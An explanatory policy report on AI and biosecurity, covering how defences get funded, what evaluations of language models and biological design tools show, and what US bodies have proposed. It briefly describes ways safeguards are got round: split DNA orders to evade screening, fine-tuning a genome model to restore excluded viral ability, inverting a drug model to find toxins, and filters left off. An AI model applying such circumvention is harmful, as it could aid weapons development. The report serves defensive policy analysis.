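# Do AI-biosecurity proposals become funded defensive programmes?

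## AI-enabled biological threats and the path from proposal to funded programme

An AI-enabled biological threat is harm from a pathogen or toxin that an AI system helped someone design, obtain, make or use. Biodefence is the work of preventing, detecting, responding to and recovering from biological threats, whether they come from natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents or attacks. Since 2023, governments, legislators and think tanks have proposed many defences against AI-enabled threats. Judging how far these proposals have progressed requires a little knowledge of biology and more knowledge of how governments come to fund programmes.

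### Language models and biological design tools

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from text and answers questions in ordinary language. A biological design tool learns from biological data, such as protein structures or genomes, and predicts or designs proteins, genes and, more recently, whole genomes. Sandbrink (2023) drew this distinction early, in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, and argued that language models could give more people access to existing capabilities, while design tools could increase the maximum harm that already skilled people can do.

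The worry about language models is that they could teach people how to make biological weapons. Unlike a search engine, which relies on users to know what to look for and piece the results together, a language model can combine many sources, explain them at a beginner's level and raise matters the beginner had not thought to ask about. Sandbrink's example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons in the 1990s. Its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology but, in Sandbrink's view, still had gaps in understanding and failed experiments that an AI assistant might have helped him overcome, though the cult also had other reasons for failing. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down. Sandbrink expects AI to help with undocumented tweaks that an expert could put into words, but hardly at all with manual skill.

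AlphaFold, the best-known AI design tool in biology, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Generative tools can work in the other direction, proposing a sequence that might have the shape or function a user specifies. In the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a committee of US scientists judged that such tools could already redesign simple molecules such as toxins, though any harm would probably stay local. The committee also found that the tools could model only some of the features that make a pathogen virulent, and that none could design a virus from scratch. That last finding now needs qualifying, because *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that researchers have used the Evo family of genome models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria,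 and that 16 of them proved viable in the laboratory. The researchers worked from a known phage, and no published study has taken a novel human pathogen from AI design through to experimental validation.

By either route, someone must still make the agent. The National Academies committee stressed that AI tools do not necessarily make this physical step easier, which is why so many proposals focus on it. The help that today's systems give a would-be attacker is measured as uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. Chan and colleagues interpret the evidence as showing uplift mainly in computer tasks and much less in laboratory work.

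The same abilities are useful in medicine, which is why people in the field call them dual-use. Vaccine designers want to know which mutations would let a virus evade the immune system so they can prepare for them, but someone who wanted such a virus would look for the same information. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists used protein language models to predict immune escape and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Chan and colleagues also describe a case from chemistry in which researchers reversed one objective of a drug-discovery model, so that it sought toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and within hours had tens of thousands of toxic candidates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says policymakers therefore face a difficult choice between restricting open biological tools and supporting their development for beneficial uses.

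### Five kinds of defence

*Model testing and safeguards* act earliest. Testers measure whether a model gives dangerous help, and developers monitor its use, restrict access or train it to refuse. Refusal suits language models but does little for design tools, which process sequences and have no representation of what the user intends. Developers of those tools instead leave sensitive data out of the training set or restrict access. Both measures have limits. The developers of Evo 2 excluded viruses known to infect humans, but other researchers partly restored the missing ability by training the model further on such viruses. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it can no longer monitor use or withdraw access. In one inventory that Chan and colleagues cite, 61.5% of the tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

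*Synthesis screening* means checking orders for custom DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, before shipping. Suppliers have mostly checked whether an order resembles a sequence of concern, a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* that fixed lists will fall behind AI-generated designs. It counts 63 entries on the main US list of regulated agents and toxins, and about 150 when export controls are included.

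*Early detection* means spotting an outbreak while it is still small, through routine surveillance of people, animals and the environment. *Medical countermeasures* are vaccines, drugs, diagnostic tests and similar products used once a threat has appeared. The National Academies committee wanted funding for both, as well as a standing partnership between government and industry, ready for an emergency and modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the US crash programme for COVID-19 vaccines. Both defences also work against natural outbreaks, so governments were funding them long before chatbots became a concern. A surveillance budget that already existed in 2022 is therefore poor evidence that an AI-biosecurity proposal succeeded.

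*Attribution* means establishing who made or released an agent, using its genetic traces and ordinary intelligence and police work. It helps defence largely through deterrence, since an attacker who expects to be identified has more to lose. It gets less attention than the others. Sandbrink mentions it only in passing, worrying that AI-written disinformation could confuse it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* omits it from its list of mitigations for biological risk.

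CSIS holds that no single measure is enough and that defences are needed at several points along the path to a weapon. An AI company can pay for safeguards on its own model, and a DNA supplier can pay to screen its own orders. But probably only a government or a very large philanthropy would pay for a national surveillance network or a vaccine stockpile that may never be needed.

### Six stages between an idea and a working defence

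A defence that needs public money usually passes through six stages. First, someone makes a proposal, which may be a think-tank paper, a bill or a professional-judgement budget (an agency's own non-binding estimate of what a task needs). A government then adopts it as policy, in a strategy or an executive order. A law gives some body the authority to act, the legislature approves money, and the body commits that money by signing contracts or awarding grants. Finally, the programme delivers a capability, such as a laboratory that runs tests or a stockpiled vaccine. Proposals can stop at any stage, and some skip one.

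In the United States, the yearly cycle opens with the President's budget request, due by the first Monday in February. Congress may ignore the request. It acts through two kinds of law. An authorisation sets up a programme or permits an agency to run one, and often names a sum. An appropriation supplies the money, usually for a single fiscal year, which runs from 1 October to 30 September. Saturno and Lynch (2023) explain in *The Appropriations Process*, a guide from Congress's research service, that the sum in an authorisation works as a procedural ceiling and that Congress need not appropriate any of it. Congress can also fund a task that no authorisation covers, so the lack of an authorising law does not prove a lack of money. In such cases the appropriation serves, in effect, as its own authorisation.

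Congress rarely passes its regular appropriations on time. By Saturno and Lynch's count in 2023, it had enacted all of them before the start of the fiscal year only four times since fiscal 1977, most recently for fiscal 1997. When it is late, it passes a continuing resolution, which funds existing activities at roughly the previous year's rate. Most continuing resolutions bar agencies from starting new activities unless Congress makes an exception. This restriction can matter more to a new defensive programme than the size of its budget, because a programme that Congress authorised in the summer may wait well into the next year for funding.

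An appropriation gives an agency authority to enter into commitments, which the Treasury pays later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Budget Authority*. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) calls such a legally binding commitment an obligation and the eventual payment an outlay. If an agency does not obligate its money within the period the law allows, the money lapses, and Congress can cancel it sooner through a rescission.

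Small programmes are hard to trace in these laws because Congress usually appropriates a lump sum to a large account, and a biosecurity project of a few million dollars may have no line of its own in the Act. The committees often explain in written reports how Congress intended the money to be used. These reports bind an agency only if the Act incorporates them, but agencies tend to follow them anyway.

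In the United Kingdom, ministers announce spending plans before Parliament votes on the money. The Chancellor sets out plans for up to five years in a Spending Review and revises them at Budgets. According to the Institute for Government's *Government spending*, Parliament does not formally vote on these longer plans and approves spending only for the current year. It does so through the Estimates, which the Scottish Fiscal Commission's *Supply Estimates* describes as how departments obtain legal authority to spend. The Commons first passes a resolution, which the Hansard Society notes has political force but is not law, so a Supply and Appropriation Act follows, typically by mid-July. An advance vote, usually worth 45% of the previous year's total, covers the months before the Act. HM Treasury's *Main Supply Estimates 2026 to 2027* (2026) reached the Commons on 29 April 2026 and sought authority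 for plans that ministers had first set at the 2025 Spending Review.

British MPs outside the government cannot propose spending increases, and their own bills cannot directly raise spending. They have no real equivalent to an American legislator's ability to write a large sum into an authorisation bill. Large British spending figures are therefore more likely to come from ministers and are closer to actual funding from the start, though Parliament authorises only one year of the spending at a time.

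After the vote, the money becomes part of a department's allocation, but the Treasury retains some control over how it is spent. HM Treasury's *Office for Value for Money* (2025) explains that each department may spend up to set limits without asking, but has needed explicit Treasury consent for larger sums and for anything "novel" or "contentious". The housing ministry's limit in 2023–24 was £10 million, so 94% of its activity needed approval, which often added six weeks or more. The Treasury planned to raise most departments' limits for 2026–27. Published totals are often too coarse to show a single project. For example, DSIT, the science and technology ministry, attributes a £722.9 million rise in its 2026–27 capital budget to its Spending Review settlement and to money moved from the previous year, but the total alone does not show whether any of it is for biosecurity.

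### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a US bill authorises $100 million a year for five years to build a network that detects outbreaks early. Congress then appropriates $20 million for the first year, and the agency obligates $15 million of it.

| Stage | Money at that point | What a press release could claim |
|---|---|---|
| A member introduces the bill | None | "Bill would invest $500 million in early detection" |
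| The authorisation becomes law | None; a ceiling of $100 million a year | "$500 million detection network signed into law" |
| Congress appropriates | $20 million, for one year | "Congress funds national detection network" |
| The agency obligates | $15 million | "Agency awards $15 million to build network" |
| The contractors deliver | Payments against the $15 million | "Network now operating", if it is |

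Each of these headlines is defensible, but the contracts come to only 3% of the $500 million in the first two, and nobody can detect an outbreak any sooner than before until the last row. A reader who remembers the $500 million may also mistake the $20 million for a deep cut. No money has been withdrawn, because the other $80 million for that year was authorised but never appropriated. If the appropriation lasts a single year, the uncommitted $5 million lapses at the end of it. If the next year opens under a continuing resolution, the network continues at a rate of about $20 million a year, whatever the authorisation allows.

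### Four questions to ask of any proposal

A funded defensive programme is a named body with approved money for a stated defensive task. Readers can use four questions to check whether a proposal has become such a programme and whether the programme has produced anything.

1. Who owns the task? An answer names an agency or an office. "The government" or "relevant departments" will not do. In Britain each department's most senior official, as its accounting officer, answers personally to Parliament for how the department uses its resources.
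2. How much money has the legislature, or a private funder, approved for it? Requests, ceilings and estimates do not count.
3. For how long? One year's money can pay for a study or a pilot. It is a weak basis for hiring specialists or for running a surveillance network.
4. What has the owner delivered? Contracts show that work has begun, and only a capability that someone can use answers the question.

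The invented network has an owner, $20 million and one year. It has delivered nothing yet.

The same questions can apply to promises from companies and philanthropies, but many of these are in-kind commitments of computing, model access or staff time instead of cash. Such commitments can be valuable, but a dollar value that the giver has put on its own product is not equivalent to a grant of that size.

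### Defences that need little public money

Some defences hardly appear in a government's budget because they are rules. A government can require a company to check its customers or test its products, and the company then bears most of the cost. The White House policy of 5 November 2026 on DNA orders works this way. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes compliance as falling on the suppliers and their customers. A search for an appropriation to match such a rule might find almost nothing, even though the government had acted.

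Whether a proposal was funded is therefore a separate question from whether it was carried out. A rule can change what suppliers do with scarcely any public money, and a well-funded programme can spend for years without producing a usable tool. For a rule, the relevant cost is that of administering it, which is smaller than the cost of the defence itself. Somebody has to write the technical standard, certify the firms and investigate those that cheat. If a policy assigns that work to an agency without funding it, the agency must take staff from other work or neglect the duty. The DNA policy assigns the standards and test protocols to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency whose budget Congress sets each year.

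## What tests of AI models show about biological risk

Most of the proposals rest on the claim that AI systems make it easier to cause harm with biology. Researchers have tested that claim by giving models exams, by watching people write plans with a model's help and, in one large trial, by having novices do laboratory work for eight weeks. Models do very well in the exams, but novices who had a model in the laboratory did little better than those without one. Much of the argument over AI and biosecurity is about how to reconcile those results.

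### Knowledge tests

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) dates from April 2025 and is one of the tests AI developers use most. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, built it with the Center for AI Safety. The questions cover laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong, and many include images. The developers of a new model called Beam write in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. They treat a high score as a sign of relevant knowledge, not of an ability to carry out an attack.

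Experts average 22.1% on the VCT. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reports a score of 58%. Both names refer to the same model, with Fable the public version and Mythos a version with looser safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic considers a score notable once it reaches the experts' average, but its recent models score so far above that threshold that it no longer distinguishes between them. Small differences in their scores also mean little. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their ranking although neither model had changed.

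Comparing results between companies is even harder. Beam's developers used only the 107 of 279 questions without images, on which experts averaged 21.1%, while Anthropic reports results for the version with images. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard to address this sort of problem, under which developers would disclose what each test covers, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions.

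Exams remain popular because they are easy to repeat and their results are easy to compare over time. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons* found that automatically marked question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic also sets longer tasks, in which a model must design the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two of these, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. The company plans to drop another test, on evading DNA-order screening, because it doubts that the scores show whether a design would work biologically.

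SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* combines several tests into a Bio Capabilities Index, which has risen steadily across generations of models. Some newer models score below their predecessors, but only because their developers have trained or configured them to refuse risky questions. A falling score can therefore mean better safeguards on a more capable model. SecureBio has also been trying to move beyond exam-style tests. In 2025 it described its aim as moving from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities.

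### Planning exercises

In a planning study, participants write a plan for a biological task, some with an AI model and some without, and experts mark the results. RAND, an American research institute, ran an early one. According to EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, an online research summary, RAND reported in January 2024 that access to AI made no statistically significant difference to plans for an attack.

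Developers have since become less reassuring about their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on stronger protections, which it called precautionary, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic science training who tried to develop such weapons. That is a weaker finding than showing that the model would help them, and many later classifications also rest on a failure to rule out danger.

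Anthropic lists uplift trials among its methods for testing Mythos 5.1, but its account of the human-run tests contains no trial scores. It relies instead on expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to develop a catastrophic scenario with the model and then rate its help from 0 to 4. No expert gave a 4, which means rare insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. Biologists gave a median of 2, which means specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts rated the model about level with a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The experts thought most of the resulting scenarios were feasible, but they had guided the model towards them.

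A separate exercise used a defensive task as a stand-in for a harmful one. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the teams included a plant-disease specialist. Independent graders scored the specialist teams slightly higher but could not reliably tell their work from the generalist teams' work, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model.

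That last figure is an opinion. Every team had the model, and nobody measured the gap between specialists and generalists without it, so the exercise can't show that AI narrows the gap. Five teams is also a very small sample.

Anthropic's less expert testers, its own science fellows, did worse. Their plans for a harmful agent were judged marginally feasible, with significant gaps in the protocols. The fellows also found that they needed their own subject knowledge to ask questions that got useful answers.

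### The laboratory trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence.

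The researchers gave participants objectives and safety training but no protocols. Participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. Those in the AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off, so refusals are unlikely to explain a poor result. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a laboratory virus.

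| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Researchers' planning assumption for the core sequence | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

Hardly anybody finished, with or without AI, although the experts and experienced forecasters had expected it to more than double the completion rate. The difference in cell-growing between people with and without models fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance among all participants, but met it among those who attended at least 35 sessions. People with models also grew cells about six days sooner.

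With only nine completions, the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect on the main outcome. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the completion rate they observed, a trial of this size would have had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that there was no effect.

They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people finished. The model estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI makes success less likely, to 2.62. Under the model, the probability that the effect is positive is 85.5%. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group.

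The records of what participants did are as useful as the averages. Models gave workable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often supplied the wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which would make sense if the difficulty lay in seeing how a procedure is done. Between weeks two and eight, people with models came to find them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. These shifts in opinion make it hard to put much weight on seven participants who felt they could not have managed without a model.

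The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, and the funder Sentinel Bio helped pay for the trial. Each had a representative on its advisory board and a say in parts of the design, but neither had authority over it.

### Why the results seem to disagree

In planning exercises, graders judge whether a plan looks workable without testing it in a laboratory. A plan can score well even if its author could not carry out one of its steps, so these exercises tend to overstate what a beginner could do in practice. They can still show which parts of a project a model helps with, and they can produce results within days of a new model's release.

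The participants also differed. Anthropic's red-teamers found that Mythos 5.1 gave optimistic plans, made scaling errors and presented guesses as figures. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught the mistakes, and others carried them forward. Hong and colleagues similarly suggest that exam scores and their own result differ because novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. If they are right, AI most helps people who already have some training, and neither a virology exam nor a trial on beginners measures that effect.

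The trial tested models that developers have since replaced several times. It ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. Since then, Anthropic alone has published assessments of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The trial is still much better evidence of cause and effect than these assessments because it had a random comparison group, but Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

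The trial left out obstacles as well as capabilities. It separated the tasks, simplified some of them and supplied the laboratory and materials. Someone working alone would have to obtain these and then combine the steps.

### How Anthropic classifies its models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of scarce, world-leading specialists.

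Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 and below CB-2. The summary of the system card gives Anthropic's judgement that the model has CB-1 capabilities. The detailed section says that nobody can tell with full confidence whether the model reaches CB-1, and that Anthropic conservatively treats it as if it does. Anthropic places the model below CB-2 because of its weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

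Anthropic's wording has become less reassuring over the year. In April, it put catastrophic risk from Claude Mythos Preview in the CB-1 category at "very low but not negligible", according to the summary in *CB Threat Models*. In September, it wrote "low, but still not negligible". In June, in a card reproduced at *Claude Fable 5*, the company called its CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. It gave Opus 5 the same pair of classifications in July.

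Anthropic changed the CB-2 threshold during this period. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May, the test went from whether a model significantly helps threat actors to whether it substitutes for scarce expertise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, called the new version strictly harder for a model to reach and objected that Anthropic had described the change as a clarification. His objection is reasonable, because on the older wording as he gives it, the June statement about well-resourced threat actors would come close to conceding that the threshold had been reached. The label remained "not CB-2" all year, so a reader who follows only the labels would miss the change.

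The labels describe what a model could do, while Anthropic's "low" describes the risk once safeguards are in place, so that rating depends on the safeguards being switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a case in which they were off. Anthropic later had another model search the human side of the chats, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic accepted that, before April 2026, a threat actor could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

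In September 2026, the American radio station WDBO carried a report that Anthropic had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. Such cases are some evidence of interest, and perhaps intent, but not of how far the people would have got if they hadn't been blocked.

### Outside checks

The public therefore relies mostly on developers' assessments of their own models. The fullest exception is SecureBio's review of the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which SecureBio read in unredacted form. *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, a round-up of biosecurity news from Homeland Security Newswire, quotes SecureBio describing the review as the first of its kind. A reviewer with that access can judge whether the withheld evidence supports the published conclusion, which is impossible from a system card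 alone.

SecureBio also tests models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Under its published rules, it asks for versions without safety filters, to see what a model could do if someone bypassed them, and keeps some questions private to detect whether a model has already seen the others. It accepts money from some developers to cover its costs, discloses this, and refuses any payment that depends on the result. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information but not unfavourable findings. SecureBio still depends on developers to invite it to test their models, and it complains that access varies between them, that they often set the scope of the tests, and that nobody requires them to act on the results.

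*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* is an outside assessment based only on public evidence. It agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but criticises how Anthropic reached that conclusion. The human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, three of them for chemistry. In an automated test of RNA design, the reviewers estimated that the human competitors had two to ten times the model's resources, which may have made the model look weaker than it is. Anthropic let outsiders examine the model for risks from autonomous behaviour but disclosed no such check for chemical and biological risk, which the reviewers found highly concerning. This is the more serious criticism because the conclusion rests heavily on the opinions of a few people Anthropic chose.

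### Biological design tools

Exams and trials with novices suit language models but are less useful for assessing biological design tools, whose likely users are already skilled. The main public assessment of design tools is still the National Academies report of March 2025, which attributed the limits it found in them largely to the available data. According to the report, AlphaFold learned from about 200,000 experimentally derived protein structures. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on the report, stresses that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas, such as protein sequences and structures, and that the report's committee regarded data as the leading indicator of what AI will be able to do next. On that view, anyone seeking early warning would watch what laboratories are measuring as closely as what AI companies are releasing.

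The committee favoured continued monitoring. *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, a news release (Fuller, 2025), presents monitoring and mitigation as conditions for benefiting from the technology. The report also took an "if-then" approach, in which further measures would follow observed changes in capability rather than speculation about them.

Some of those changes have happened, most clearly with the bacteriophage genomes written with Evo. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Johns Hopkins researchers responded in *Science* by warning of urgent biosafety and biosecurity questions. Forkast also cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which raises the possibility of novel biological threats from states that maintain offensive weapons programmes. States have the laboratories and staff that a novice lacks, so a tool that extends what experts can do may matter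 more when a state uses it.

The distinction between language models and specialist biological tools is also becoming less clear. Anthropic now tests its language models on design work, such as an RNA task that 57 human specialists have attempted, and reports that Mythos 5.1 leads on most of its life-science benchmarks, including protein design. Specialist tools are still hard for non-specialists to use. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a journalist with a doctorate in neuroscience describes searching AlphaFold's database for a protein she half remembered and getting lost in the results. A language model that could choose the tool, run it and interpret the output would remove some of that difficulty, but users would still have to physically make and test the design.

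### Worried and sceptical readings

SecureBio sees the record as a warning. It expects biology to follow cyber security, where models passed one recognised milestone after another until Claude Mythos alarmed governments. But it doubts that anyone will see a single clear threshold in biology. A person still has to obtain materials and work through laboratory constraints, so the danger is more likely to grow gradually as models provide more help, and governments may notice late. NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also thinks advancing AI is likely to lower the barriers for malicious actors.

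Newser's *On This AI Front, 'Very Large Potential for Destruction'* summarises what David Relman, a microbiologist and federal biosecurity adviser, told the *New York Times* about testing a chatbot for a large AI company. He said the chatbot gave him harmful ideas he had not thought to ask for, and described a "level of deviousness and cunning that I just found chilling". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports similar fears among the heads of AI companies, who worry that AI will speed up work that now requires rare expertise, specialised equipment and years of failed experiments.

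Sceptics base their argument on those failed experiments. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University has interviewed former scientists from the US and Soviet weapons programmes. In Semafor's 2023 article *AI assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, she said that people imagine new technologies developing in a straight line and forget "the challenges and the contingencies of the people using them". The pseudonymous writer Cremieux, in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, accuses Anthropic of making strong claims about biological risk with poor public evidence of biological competence, and fears these claims will lead to onerous regulation of useful science.

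The two camps could accept every number in the laboratory trial and still disagree. A sceptic would point to the core sequence, which about one person in seventeen finished and where those with AI did no better, while a worried reader would point to the 21 steps out of 22 and to the models released since. They disagree mostly about what to assume until there is better evidence. In 2023 sceptics could argue that models knew too little to matter, but the exam results have since refuted that. Their claim that laboratory work is difficult still holds, at least for beginners. A trial with current models and moderately trained participants would test that claim much more rigorously than any existing evidence does.

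### What a budget-maker can take from the tests

A finance ministry could not set a budget from the estimate of 1.4 times alone, even if it ignored the wide interval. If one attempt in a thousand would have succeeded before, the estimate implies that 1.4 in a thousand would succeed now. The ministry would also need to know how many people will try, how much damage a success would do and how far a given defence would reduce that damage. Exams, planning exercises and laboratory trials measure none of these. An attack could also do so much damage that a large budget would be justified at either rate.

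The tests are also of little help in choosing between defences. A higher virology score supports stricter safeguards on models, closer checks on DNA orders and faster vaccines equally well. The laboratory trial comes closest to showing where a would-be attacker would get stuck, because so few people completed the DNA and virus tasks. But the researchers provided the materials, so the trial did not measure how hard they would be to buy, and order checks are meant to make buying them harder. The value of a vaccine programme depends heavily on natural outbreaks, which chatbot tests do not measure.

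Repeating the same tests on each new generation of models can show whether the danger is growing, and SecureBio's index suggests that the capabilities behind it are growing. A government could use such a result as a trigger, similar to the National Academies' if-then approach, and release money from a reserve when a trial with current models crosses an agreed threshold. It would need other evidence to decide how large the reserve should be and what to buy with it.

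## What governments, think tanks and legislators have proposed, and at what price

Tests of AI models do not settle which defences to buy or how much to spend on them. Since 2025 the White House, a congressional commission, several think tanks and an AI company have made proposals, and members of Congress have put some of them into bills. Most of the proposals name a task and many name an office that could do it, but far fewer give a cost. Three of eight prominent American documents do, and the only sum reserved specifically for work on AI and biology is $8 million a year.

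The eight are selected from a much larger literature, so these counts apply only to them and not to the whole debate. A proposal is evidence only of what its author wanted, so finding out whether anyone acted on it requires budgets and case histories.

### The AI Action Plan's three actions

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, lists three actions under the heading "Invest in Biosecurity". Melissa Hopkins discusses each of them in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. She works at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which had recommended similar measures, so her comments on what the actions would need are more useful than her approval of them.

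One proposed action would require institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen sequences and verify customers. The government would enforce this requirement instead of relying on voluntary statements of compliance.

Another action deals with split orders, in which a buyer divides a dangerous sequence into fragments, orders them from different companies and joins them afterwards. No supplier can currently tell whether a fragment it sells would complete something ordered elsewhere. Under the plan, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is to bring government and industry together to design a way of sharing data about suspicious customers. Hopkins suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) appoint a third party to run a database of possible fragments. Suppliers would report to it but would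 never see each other's orders. The OSTP meeting would cost very little, but the database that should come out of it would need a budget, which Hopkins thinks Congress would probably have to provide.

The remaining action is to build and maintain tests of AI models for national-security risks. The plan involves the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within NIST that evaluates models by agreement with their developers, along with the security agencies and research institutions. Hopkins worries about the cost of this action too. AI companies already run large numbers of biological tests on their models, and she doubts that CAISI could keep that up. She wants it to start from the worst outcome, a pandemic, identify the capabilities that could cause one, and write tests only for those. Most of the work would be on language models, since she thinks only a very small number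 of biological design tools currently deserve the same scrutiny.

Her guide gives no dollar figure for any of the three actions. The only deadline it mentions for them is 1 August 2025, which an earlier executive order had set for an updated framework to implement the DNA-screening rule. The plan's wider provisions on testing come closest to a measurable target, by having CAISI convene agencies and researchers at least twice a year.

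### From $15 billion for biotechnology to $8 million for AI safety standards

In April 2025, three months before the plan, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology proposed a far larger sum in its final report. It wanted the government to spend at least $15 billion on biotechnology over five years and hoped this would also attract private capital. Congress had created the commission, an independent body in the legislative branch, through the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025).

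Most of the $15 billion would go towards industrial and research policy for competing with China, rather than biodefence. The National Law Review, a legal news site, lists 18 top-priority recommendations, including a biotechnology office in the White House, an investment fund for start-ups and a network of plants where companies could scale up production. Several concern security, meaning keeping data and supply chains out of Chinese hands. Only one is mainly about preventing biological harm, and it asks Congress to direct the executive branch to advance "safe, secure, and responsible" research. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that the commission suggested spending $5 billion over five years on a single research challenge, making biotechnology predictable enough to engineer.

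In September 2025, NTI asked Congress to reserve at least 1 to 2% of federal biotechnology investment for innovation in biosecurity and biosafety. It based its figure on the commission's $15 billion over five years, which gives $150 million to $300 million, or $30 million to $60 million a year. Under this method, safety spending would grow along with the technology. But Congress would have to approve the larger sum first, and the method starts from what the government might spend on biotechnology, without estimating what the defensive work would cost.

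NTI also wanted an independent national agency to govern bioscience and biotechnology, covering threats to people, animals and plants. Many federal agencies now share responsibility for biosafety and biosecurity, which NTI thinks leaves gaps in the oversight of dual-use research. The new agency is NTI's most ambitious request, and the one without a price. NTI also asked for rules requiring agencies to review biosecurity risks before funding research, and requiring federally funded scientists to buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders.

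In the same document, NTI proposed giving CAISI at least $8 million a year to develop safety standards for AI in biology, involve more outside experts and promote good practice. NTI gave no breakdown, so it is hard to tell whether the money would cover a test programme or only a standards team.

CSIS also asked for money for CAISI and for NIST as a whole, but in its executive summary it specified only that their funding should match their responsibilities. It pointed out that the administration was proposing to cut both bodies' budgets even though the administration's own plan relied on them. CSIS wanted CAISI to test the most advanced biological design tools, including non-commercial ones, with help from an interagency taskforce on AI and national security and from AI safety institutes abroad. It also wanted OSTP and other agencies to plan a standard screening system that uses AI to judge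 what a sequence does, instead of checking it against a fixed list. Sequences with riskier functions would get closer checks, which might spare suppliers some work on harmless orders.

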